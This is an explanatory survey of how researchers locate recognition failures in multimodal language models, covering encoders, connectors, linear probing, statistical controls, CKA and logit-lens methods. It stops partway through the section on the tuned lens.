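# Locating perceptual failures layer by layer in multimodal language models

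## The stages between signal and answer where recognition can fail

A multimodal language model takes images or sounds as input alongside text. Users can ask it about any attribute of that input, such as how many people stand in a street, which way one of them faces, what language a speaker uses, or whether she sounds angry. Models often make recognition failures, which are wrong answers about attributes that are plain to anyone who looks or listens. Researchers try to find where in the network these failures arise, because the repair depends on the location.

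Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to render images of a truck five metres ahead with one blinker on. They asked InternVL3.5-2B, a small open-weight model, which blinker was on, and gave it two possible answers, left and right. It chose correctly for 50.0% of the images, which is chance level. When asked which way a pedestrian was walking, it scored 53.0%.

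The two failures look the same from the answers alone. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the vector the model uses to produce the first word of its answer. The probe identified the correct blinker 99.9% of the time but the correct walking direction only 63.0% of the time. Information about the blinker's side had therefore reached the end of the network, even though the model answered incorrectly. The pedestrian's direction was mostly missing from that final vector, which doesn't show where in the network it was lost.

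### From signal to answer

Developers usually build a multimodal language model by joining an encoder already trained on images or sound to a language model already trained on text, with a connector, often called a projector, between them (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*).

The encoder cuts an image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers in which patches exchange information, and the resulting vectors are called features. The connector then converts the features into vectors that the language model accepts. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of neighbouring features into a single vector (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). InternVL3.5 splits a large image into tiles and encodes them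 in parallel, so features from different tiles first interact inside the language model.

Sound takes a similar path, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes for the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B. A filterbank measures the sound's energy in each of a set of frequency bands, and the encoder processes these measurements in 40-millisecond chunks. Two convolution layers shorten the sequence, and twelve further layers, which combine convolution with attention, relate each moment to the sound around it. The language model receives the resulting vectors directly, without their being rounded to a fixed set of sound symbols.

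Many vision encoders learned by matching pictures to text, and audio encoders often started out as speech recognisers. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Omni uses a modified version of Whisper, a transcription model. Training for transcription rewards getting the words right, so whether the encoder also preserves a speaker's mood needs to be measured.

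Inside the language model everything becomes one sequence of positions, each holding a token. A text token is a word or a piece of one, which the model looks up in a table of vectors. The positions that carry image or sound features are the input tokens. At every layer the model holds one vector per position, the hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer $l$ updates the hidden state $h$ at position $i$ like this:

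$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions, weighted by the relevance scores the layer computes for them. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. Each layer adds these terms to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so each position has a running sum, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole depth of the model. What an early layer adds stays in the sum until later additions cancel or outweigh it, and an experimenter can read or change the sum at any layer.

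In these language models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the hidden states of the image tokens can depend on the question only if the question comes before the image. The last token of the prompt, called the answer position, is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. The model multiplies the final hidden state at this position by an output matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, which has about 150,000 entries in the models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested. If the model takes its top choice, the entry with the highest score becomes the first word of the answer.

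An attribute can therefore affect that word only if attention moves it from the input tokens to the answer position. Earlier studies that Theodoridis and colleagues review found that the last token attends mainly to other text tokens, which suggests that visual information passes through the words of the question first. According to work cited in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), most of the transfer from image tokens to text tokens happens in the middle layers.

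### Where an attribute can get lost

Following the signal forwards, there are five places to look.

1. The encoder never captures the attribute. A pedestrian 30 metres away fills about 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image, and a blinker is much smaller than a pedestrian. No later stage can recover what the encoder discards; the language model can only guess from the rest of the scene. Training does not always offer a way out either. Google DeepMind kept the Gemma 4 encoders frozen during pre-training, so the language model's errors at that stage never changed what the encoder keeps.

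2. The connector degrades the attribute. Coarse content usually gets through: *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on the connector output of 13 models could tell which of 20 categories an image belonged to with 74.4% to 78.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 5%. Finer attributes are less safe. In InternVL3.5, Theodoridis and colleagues found that the connector was a strong bottleneck for the direction an object faces. They did not see this in the other models they tested.

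3. The language model does not carry the attribute to the answer position. Sometimes the attribute sits in the input tokens in a form that still needs work. Which way a bicycle points can depend on how its parts lie across several patches, and some layer has to turn that arrangement into something like "left" before the answer position can use it. For objects close to the camera, Theodoridis and colleagues place the main trouble with orientation here.

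4. The attribute arrives too late. A fact that reaches the answer position near the top of the stack has few layers left to act on it. Nikankin and colleagues, in work from 2025 that Theodoridis and colleagues summarise, found that image representations come to line up with language only deep in the network, which leaves little room for further processing.

5. Something else outweighs the attribute. The answer position holds the correct value, and other contributions push another word higher. One candidate is a language prior, a preference for an answer that the model learned from text and that it would favour whatever the picture showed. Another is competition among near-synonyms in the vocabulary, which can split the score that the correct word needs.

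Failures at these stages can combine, and the stage where an attribute stops affecting the answer may not be where the problem began. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) compares two models with the same connector design, 7-billion-parameter language model and training procedure. Only the vision encoder differs. One model uses SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, and the other uses DINOv2, which was trained without text. The language model could use SigLIP's features but was largely unaffected by DINOv2's. The difference was greatest for attributes that captions seldom mention, such as object count and size. Someone who examined only the DINOv2 model would see that its visual input had little effect on the language model and might retrain the language model, but the comparison suggests that the problem lies in the encoder.

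### Encoding failure and use failure

A recognition failure is an encoding failure if the chosen method cannot read the attribute from the hidden states at the stage examined. It is a use failure if the method can read the attribute there but the attribute does not determine the answer. InternVL3.5's trouble with the blinker is a clear example of a use failure at the answer position.

Both definitions mention a method because failing to read an attribute with one method does not prove that the information is absent. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors over the whole image, a linear probe could hardly identify the side of the blinker. When they averaged the same encoder's vectors separately over the left and right parts of the image, the probe identified it fairly well at five metres in two of the models, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. Similarly, an attribute can become easier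 to read from one layer to the next because the layers rearrange the information they have, even though they receive no new information about the image.

The stage at which a failure is judged matters just as much. If a probe can read a bicycle's direction at the encoder's output but not at the answer position, the failure is a use failure when judged at the encoder and an encoding failure when judged at the answer position. Both labels are correct, but neither is very informative unless the stage is stated.

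Theodoridis and colleagues settle this by always judging at the last layer. If a linear probe cannot read the attribute there, they call it a perceptual failure. If the probe can read it and the model still answers wrongly, they call it a cognitive failure. These correspond to encoding failure and use failure at the answer position. Oddly, the bicycle example then counts as a perceptual failure, even though the encoder captured the bicycle's direction and the language model lost it.

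Other authors use "perceptual" more loosely, for any wrong answer about what the input contains. VisOnlyQA, a benchmark that Kamoi and colleagues published in 2025, aims to measure visual perception separately from reasoning, based on the models' answers. By that usage the blinker case is a perception error, while Theodoridis and colleagues consider it the opposite. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) uses another term, "representation-action gap", for models that take both sound and images, though its evidence is weaker for sound than for vision.

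Many results fall between the two categories. If a probe reads the pedestrian's direction with 63.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, the final hidden state contains some information about the direction, but not enough to support reliable answers. It is fair to call this mostly an encoding failure.

### Two designs that break the sequence

The connector described so far is a single module between the encoder and the language model, but Qwen3-VL has several. The final encoder features enter at the language model's input as usual. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three earlier layers of the encoder, passes each set through its own connector, and adds the results to the hidden states at the image positions in the first three language-model layers. The design adapts an older one called DeepStack. It is easy to implement because the residual stream is already a running sum, so the extra features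 can be added directly.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entrance matters by sending different versions of one photograph through each. They recoloured a single object, such as a bus, from red to blue, fed the edited version to either the main entrance or the later ones, and asked for the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, an edit at the main entrance changed 65% to 74% of the answers, while an edit at the later ones changed none. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers followed the later entrances and 5% followed the main one.

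Qwen3-VL's side entrances did matter, however, in a second test with synthetic images of striped shapes. Du and colleagues blurred the image at every entrance until both Qwen models lost 50 percentage points of accuracy on the direction of the stripes, then restored the clean image at the later entrances only. The 32B model regained 48 points, while the 8B model regained only 8. An attribute that a probe cannot find in the output of Qwen3-VL's main connector may therefore still reach the language model by another route. How well that works depends on the size of the model and probably on the attribute.

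Gemma 4 12B goes further and drops the encoders. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a design in which the language model does the visual processing itself. A single matrix multiplication, plus some positional information, turns each 48×48-pixel patch into a token. Audio is preprocessed even less. The model cuts the raw waveform into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 samples and projects each piece directly into the language model's input space. One second of speech becomes 25 tokens, each computed without reference to the others.

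Gemma still has to do the encoder's work, and Harwath and colleagues find that it does so in roughly the first 12 of its 48 layers. They tested it on OmniBench, a set of 1,142 questions that each require both a picture and a recording to answer. They ran the picture, the recording and the question through the early layers separately, then merged them at a chosen layer. Accuracy stayed near the normal 40.4% when they merged at or before layer 12. With later merging it fell, eventually to the 25% expected from guessing. The early layers can therefore process picture and sound separately, as two encoders would, with little loss of accuracy.

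The boundary can be hard to spot from the input tokens. In Inkling-Small, a much larger encoder-free model from Thinking Machines Lab, accuracy also dropped when the merge came after layer 12, yet the image and sound tokens hardly changed with context at any depth. The marker tokens that separate one kind of input from the next did change, so examining only the image and sound positions would have missed where the exchange takes place.

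Failures are easier to locate in a model without an encoder. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, point out that when an encoder comes first, probing only the language model's layers cannot show whether a change in the representation of speech happened in those layers or earlier. In Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder, almost all of the processing happens in layers that the probe can reach.

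## Trained probes and what their accuracy shows

Classifying a recognition failure as an encoding failure or a use failure depends on what a probe can detect, so the diagnosis is only as good as the probe. The method comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher freezes the network, collects its hidden states at one layer for many labelled inputs, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from those states. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

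### A probing study step by step

The blinker experiment from the driving simulator followed the usual procedure. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered 500 images per answer at each distance and split them by simulated town into 400 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing, with the test images taken from a town absent from the training images. They ran each image through the model once, together with the question, and saved the output of every encoder layer, the connector and every language-model layer.

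A linear probe needs one vector per image, but an encoder layer produces one per patch. The simplest remedy is to average, or pool, the $n$ patch vectors at layer $l$:

$$\mathbf{v}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_i^{(l)}$$

The next step standardises each dimension of the pooled vector $\mathbf{f}^{(l)}$, using the mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}$ and standard deviation $\boldsymbol{\sigma}^{(l)}$ of the training images only. The probe then multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$:

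$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}^{(l)} = \frac{\mathbf{f}^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}}{\boldsymbol{\sigma}^{(l)}}, \qquad \mathbf{z}^{(l)} = W\tilde{\mathbf{f}}^{(l)} + b$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}^{(l)}$ holds one score per class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class. Standardising helps because the spread of the raw values differs a lot between layers, which makes some probes harder to train than others and would distort the curve. It doesn't change which classes a linear probe can separate in principle, because $W$ and $b$ could compensate for the rescaling.

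Theodoridis and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each probe and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They repeated the training ten times and reported the average test accuracy.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. They trained a probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each speaker had been the test speaker once. A probe that had learned only how particular people sound when whispering would do badly on a new speaker.

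Rahul and colleagues, who probed the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B, took two more precautions. They sampled the training and test examples once and reused them at every layer, so that differences between layers could not come from the sampling. They also gave the model audio with no text, because an instruction placed before the audio would have changed the hidden states at the audio positions through attention, and the probe's input would have mixed information from the instruction and the audio.

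### What averaging hides

Pooling discards information, which can include the attribute under study. Suppose an encoder puts a 1 in the vector for the patch with the lit blinker and a 0 in the vector for the patch with the unlit one, and neither vector encodes its patch's position. Changing which blinker is lit swaps the two values but leaves their average at 0.5, so no probe that reads only the average can tell the two images apart.

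Averaging each half of the image separately and joining the two results avoids this:

$$\mathbf{v}_{sp}^{(l)} = [\mathbf{v}_{left}^{(l)}, \mathbf{v}_{right}^{(l)}]$$

Now the first image gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1). This difference let probes on the two halves identify the blinker's side, even though Theodoridis and colleagues got almost nothing from the whole-image average. At five metres, these probes scored about 0.85 in Ovis2.5 and 0.73 in Qwen3-VL, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

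A probe on the whole-image average can find an attribute only if individual patch vectors carry it. Ovis2.5's encoder scored about 0.76 on which side of the road a pedestrian was on, even after averaging over the whole image, so its patch vectors must contain some information about each patch's location. A low score on the halves is stronger evidence of an encoding failure than a low score on the whole-image average, but two halves are still very coarse, and a probe on them could also miss an attribute that depends on a finer arrangement.

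Averaging over time also loses information. A rising pitch and a falling pitch can have the same mean, and Koduru and colleagues concede that their time averages may lose some of what makes laughter recognisable. The pooling method therefore has to suit the attribute being probed. Rahul and colleagues probed single 40-millisecond tokens to identify speech sounds, and averaged over the recording only for properties of the whole utterance, such as the speaker's gender.

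Researchers also have to choose which positions inside the language model to probe. Theodoridis and colleagues joined the average of the image tokens to the vector at the answer position, so their layer-by-layer probes could succeed using information from either one. To compare probes with the model's own answers, they trained a separate set on the answer position alone, because a high score from the combined probes might only have shown that the attribute was still present in the image tokens.

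### How much an accuracy is worth

Raw accuracies are hard to compare when the number of possible answers differs. Guessing gets 50% of two-way questions right but only 20% of five-way ones. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore report chance-corrected accuracy, where $a_o$ is the observed accuracy and $a_c$ the accuracy of guessing:

$$a' = \frac{a_o - a_c}{1 - a_c}$$

A probe that counts pedestrians from zero to four with 84% accuracy scores (0.84 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.80. A probe that picks the correct blinker 90% of the time also scores (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80, because both close 80% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy. Accuracy below chance counts as zero.

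The formula assumes that guessing gives every class an equal chance, which suits balanced data. If 90% of the recordings were neutral, a probe could reach 90% accuracy by always predicting "neutral". For unbalanced labels, Rahul and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores each class separately and then averages the scores, and they compare the result with that of a predictor that always picks the most common class.

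Small test sets are a further problem. Fifty test images for each of two answers make 100 images, and 90 correct out of 100 does not pin the accuracy down very well. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true values for an observed proportion $\hat{p}$ out of $n$ trials:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

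If a probe classifies 90 of 100 examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 83% to 94%. After chance correction, the interval is roughly 0.65 to 0.89, so a gap of a few points between neighbouring layers means little on its own. Theodoridis and colleagues recomputed all their results at the lower end of this interval and found that the broad patterns held.

Repeating the training ten times does not narrow the interval, because every run used the same test images. The runs' scores differed by only about 0.02 on average, but that figure reflects variation in training and leaves out variation in which images were rendered. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the Wilson interval, because the formula treats the images as independent and most test sets came from a single town.

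Picking the best layer adds another source of luck. Gemma 4 12B has 49 sets of hidden states, counting the input, and the highest score among them may be due to noise. Rahul and colleagues therefore also report the range of layers around the peak that reach at least 95% of its score. For the speaker's gender, the peak is at layer 8 but the range runs from layer 1 to layer 33, so the peak doesn't show that the model determines gender at layer 8.

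### Why accuracy rises and falls with depth

Probe accuracy often rises in deeper layers. When Rahul and colleagues probed Gemma 4 12B for pitch, $R^2$ rose from −0.02 at the language model's input to 0.93 after four layers. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average pitch.

It is tempting to say that those four layers added information about the sound, but they can't have. Let $Y$ be the attribute, $X$ the input, and $S^{(l)}$ the hidden states at all positions of layer $l$. Each layer computes its states from those of the layer before and from nothing else, and the data-processing inequality then applies:

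$$I(Y; S^{(l+1)}) \le I(Y; S^{(l)}) \le I(Y; X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No processing step can increase it.

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, though, while a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The input to Gemma's first layer is a linear projection of raw sound samples, so a probe there computes a weighted sum of those samples. Turning a waveform upside down reverses the sign of any such sum but leaves the pitch unchanged, so the probe's failure at the input is unsurprising. The early layers can compute non-linear functions of the samples and put the result in a form that the probe can use.

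Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this distinction precise. Intercepted messages in cipher have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, yet they are worthless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. Usable information is defined relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

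The first term is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for the best predictor in the family without any input, and the second is what remains for the best predictor given the hidden state $h$. If the family contains every possible function, the difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information. If the family is restricted, processing can increase this difference. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of deciphering a text.

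A signal that looks strong by one measure can also turn out to contain little usable information. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested whether audio-language models distinguish questions from statements by intonation alone. When they scored each hidden state with the model's own output matrix, the question ranked above the statement in 81% to 83% of pairs. But linear probes on the same hidden states found only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of usable information out of a possible 1 bit, with wide error margins. The model has to label a single recording, and doing that confidently is harder than ranking two recordings correctly.

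The inequality covers all positions taken together. At a single position, or in an average over positions, the information itself can increase because attention brings it in from other positions. This probably contributes to the pitch result as well, since Gemma's audio tokens start out with no context. Qwen3-VL needs extra care because image features also enter directly at the first three language-model layers, so those layers don't depend only on the layer before.

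Alain and Bengio found that linear separability rose at every layer of the networks they studied. They attributed this to the networks being trained to classify with a linear final layer, which pushed the classes to become linearly separable by the end. A multimodal language model is trained to predict the next word, which puts no such pressure on most attributes. If a speaker's mood seldom helps with that prediction, nothing in training keeps the mood linearly readable.

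A fall in probe accuracy is common and does not necessarily mean that the model has lost information about the attribute. The information may have moved to tokens that the probe does not read, or it may have taken a form that a linear probe cannot use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the second case, in which a strongly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information with an attribute but little usable information about it.

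In the spoken-dialogue model Chroma-4B, Koduru and colleagues could use a probe to read speaking style with about 85% accuracy in the audio encoder, but only 58% at the entry to the backbone, the later stack of layers. Twelve layers after the entry, accuracy was back at 80%. The backbone could not have recovered the style from the entry if it had been lost there. The information must have either survived in something the probe missed, such as other positions or a pattern over time that averaging erased, or reached the backbone by another path.

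One way to check for non-linear encoding is to train a more powerful probe. Koduru and colleagues trained one at 19 layers across their four models, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. It never beat the linear probe by more than 0.4 percentage points and was a point worse on average. They conclude that linear probes were already near the ceiling. That is plausible, but such a network can approximate any linear classifier, so its lower scores must come from how it was trained. With only four speakers to learn from, it may have overfitted, and the result doesn't rule out information in a non-linear form.

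A linear probe is the right instrument at the very end of the model, where the final hidden state at the answer position passes only through a normalisation step and the output matrix, which is linear. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that anything still in non-linear form after the normalisation cannot affect the output. If a well-trained linear probe fails there, the attribute is missing in linear form, the only form that could have affected the first word of the answer.

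### Ruling out shortcuts

A probe's high accuracy may come more from the probe or the data than from the hidden states. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives two reasons for keeping probes small. A large probe may learn the task by itself, and it needs more training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, object to Alain and Bengio's comparison of a probe to a thermometer. They compare it instead to a craftsperson, whose product depends on skill as well as materials.

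To measure the skill on its own, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. Their probes predicted grammatical categories from a language model's hidden states. A probe might label "walk" as a verb because it has memorised that word, without reading anything about grammar. So they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, relabelled the whole corpus accordingly, and trained the same kind of probe again. Since "walk" always gets the same random label, a probe can learn the task, but only by memorising. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

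$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech, which is one reason linear probes are still the default.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a hidden state cannot help a probe predict random word labels. A hidden state that identifies the word does help, because the label depends only on the word. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and this probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

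Studies of sound and images mostly use a simpler control, which shuffles the labels across examples. Rahul and colleagues ran it at every layer, and scores stayed near chance apart from some erratic results for pitch and loudness in the deeper layers. This is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so a probe trained on them should score at chance however much it memorises. The control can detect mistakes in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into training, but not shortcuts in the data.

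Shuffling labels within groups can show whether a probe relies only on a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other signal. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on the shuffled ones. A driving study could use the same control by shuffling labels only among images from the same town.

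Untrained networks provide another baseline. A network with random weights still passes on much of its input, including crude cues such as loudness, which a probe can use. Peng and Nuchged ran randomly initialised audio encoders through the same procedure and measured the trained encoders' scores against theirs. In one case, the comparison changed the conclusion. Probes on Phi-4-multimodal's audio encoder reached at most 52% accuracy on the VESUS recordings, which cover four emotions. That is about twice chance, but probes on the untrained encoder scored even higher, so the result is not evidence that the encoder learned anything about emotion from training.

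Choosing inputs carefully removes many shortcuts before any probe is trained. In everyday speech, sad sentences tend to contain sad words, so a probe for sadness could succeed from the words alone. Koduru and colleagues' recordings avoid this because the same speaker says the same sentence in every style. The simulated driving scenes are stricter because they use counterfactual images, which differ only in the attribute being probed.

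Testing a probe on unseen data shows whether it has learned the attribute or something peculiar to its training set. Speaker identification can't be tested on held-out speakers, because a probe can identify only the speakers in its training data. The 99.7% accuracy that Rahul and colleagues achieved at layer 6 therefore shows only that the hidden states keep the known speakers apart. Theodoridis and colleagues tested their simulator-trained probes on real street photographs, where the probes detected a pedestrian's presence with 81.5% to 97.6% accuracy. The counting results were less certain. Qwen3-VL's probe got 32 of 52 photographs right, with a Wilson interval of about 48% to 74%. They had no real photographs for testing blinker detection.

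They also compared the weights of separately trained probes. If a probe for pedestrians and a probe for traffic barrels have both learned a general direction for "something is there", their weight vectors should point roughly the same way. Probes for the same attribute generally resembled each other more than probes for different attributes, but the resemblance was weak for orientation, where the probes had little success.

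### Comparing hidden states without a probe

Some measures need no classifier at all. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of hidden states for $n$ matched examples. Put one set in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other in the rows of $Y$, and subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

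where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if examples that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other, in the same proportions, and it approaches 0 if the two layouts are unrelated.

Koduru and colleagues put one speaking style in $X$ and another in $Y$, matched by sentence and speaker. In Whisper-large-v2, the CKA between styles stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 in every layer, while probe accuracy for the seven styles rose from about 51% to about 83%. They conclude that high CKA does not show that information is absent. The two results can both hold because CKA subtracts the means of $X$ and $Y$ before comparing them. If whispering shifted every sentence's hidden state by the same vector, the subtraction would remove the shift completely and CKA would be exactly 1, but a linear probe could still detect the shift easily.

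Class-distance ratios are simpler. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, measured the average cosine distance $\overline{d}$, which grows with the angle between two vectors, over different kinds of pairs of recordings. They divided the distance between different speakers saying the same words by the distance between recordings of one speaker saying different words:

$$r = \frac{\overline{d}(\text{same words, different speakers})}{\overline{d}(\text{same speaker, different words})}$$

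A ratio below 1 means that the words shape the hidden states more than the voice does. With Whisper-Small as the encoder, the ratio was 0.841 at the encoder's output and 0.897 at the end of the language model, so the voice had not faded relative to the words. A ratio near 1 could mean that voice and words matter equally, or that neither matters and something else, such as background noise, determines all the distances, so the ratio is best read alongside a probe.

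### Decodable does not mean used

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the shortcomings of the method. The most important one for locating failures is that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use, because the probe is trained separately from the model and picks up whatever predicts the label.

Using a probe, Rahul and colleagues could still read the speaker's gender from Gemma 4 12B's audio tokens at the last layer. Hidden states at the last layer do not feed into any other position, so what the probe read there could not have influenced an answer given later in the sequence. Rahul and colleagues therefore present their results as a map of where information is accessible and do not claim that the model uses it. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

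A model can be more accurate than a probe trained on its hidden states. Jo and colleagues treat probe accuracy as an upper bound on what the model can do, but one of their results goes against this. In a model that combined Whisper-Tiny with Qwen3.5-4B, a probe on the last language-model layer identified emotions in the IEMOCAP recordings with 56.5% accuracy, while the model's own multiple-choice answers were 79.5% correct. The output matrix is itself a linear classifier applied to the final hidden state, so a linear classifier at least that good already existed, and training the probe did not find it. The probe may have been trained on too few examples, or it may have read a different position from the one that produces the answer.

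## Reading hidden states as words with the logit lens and its variants

A model's output matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, which is possible because they have the same number of dimensions. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples or training, and it can return any word in the vocabulary.

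Write $F_i^{(k)}$ for everything that layer $k$ adds at position $i$. In a model with $L$ layers, the final hidden state is the state at layer $l$ plus all the later additions:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_i^{(k)}$$

The model normalises this vector, multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$ and applies softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as the same calculation with every later addition set to zero:

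$$p_i^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(h_i^{(l)})\right)$$

The normalisation $N$ usually divides the vector by its size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. The division scales every word's score equally, so it can't change their ranking, but the gains can. Some studies omit $N$, so their rankings may differ from those computed with it.

The result is meaningful because the residual stream is a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Each word has a row in the output matrix, and a word scores highly if the hidden state points in the direction of its row. If layer 12 adds a component in the direction of "dog", the sum carries it forward, and the lens can detect it long before the model produces a word.

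A network doesn't have to work this way, though. If one layer rotated every hidden state and the last layer rotated it back, the answers would stay the same. A linear probe trained on the rotated states would do as well as before, but the logit lens would return nonsense.

Belrose and colleagues found a milder version of this in real language models, where hidden states differ more in their statistics the further apart their layers are. The updates that later layers add also have a non-zero average, which the model may rely on and the lens leaves out. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over words differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token. An early layer can therefore hold an attribute that the lens fails to show.

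### Choosing among a fixed set of labels

Most questions about attributes have a short list of possible answers, so researchers often compare only the words on that list. For a label set $Y$, the layer's choice is

$$\hat{y}_i^{(l)} = \underset{y \in Y}{\text{argmax}}\; p_i^{(l)}(y)$$

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) scores each layer of an audio-language model by the share of recordings for which the lens gives the correct label a higher probability than any other label. For example, if the labels are "happy" and "sad", and the lens at layer 15 gives "happy" a probability of 0.003 and "sad" 0.001, the layer's answer is "happy", even though 99.6% of the probability is on other tokens. Random guessing would score $1/|Y|$, where $Y$ is the set of labels.

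Ignoring 99.6% of the probability is more reasonable than it sounds. Softmax preserves order, so the layer chooses "happy" whenever

$$(w_{happy} - w_{sad}) \cdot N(h_i^{(l)}) > 0$$

where $w_{happy}$ and $w_{sad}$ are the two words' rows in the output matrix. This is the decision rule of a linear probe, except that the weights come from the model instead of from training on labelled examples.

The drawback is the fixed threshold. If the model is generally biased toward "happy", the lens may rank it first for every recording, even when the margin is consistently smaller for the sad ones. A trained probe would correct for this with its bias term. With the lens, a researcher can make a similar correction by subtracting each word's average score across many inputs.

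A high label-set score is also weak evidence that the correct word ranks high in the full vocabulary. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts sound, to choose among four answers. The choice was correct 40.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but the correct answer's median rank among all 152,064 vocabulary entries was 2,297.

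The output matrix has a row for each token but none for a phrase, so researchers must decide how to score a label of several tokens. They usually score only the first token. That fails if two labels begin with the same token, so Fan and colleagues kept only clips whose correct answer had a distinctive first token. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens ignores their order. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

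The Concept Lens method uses the highest-ranked tokens as clues. If "black" ranks highly in a text about gravity, the model generates completions such as "black hole". Concept Lens then runs each candidate phrase through the model in a fixed sentence, derives a vector from the resulting hidden states, and compares it with the hidden state under study. In tests on five text models, the best version ranked the intended phrase in the top ten for 54.5% of prompts. Most misses occurred because the model never generated the intended phrase.

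### Replacing the missing layers

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, corrects for drift with a learned matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$p_i^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(A_l h_i^{(l)} + b_l)\right)$$

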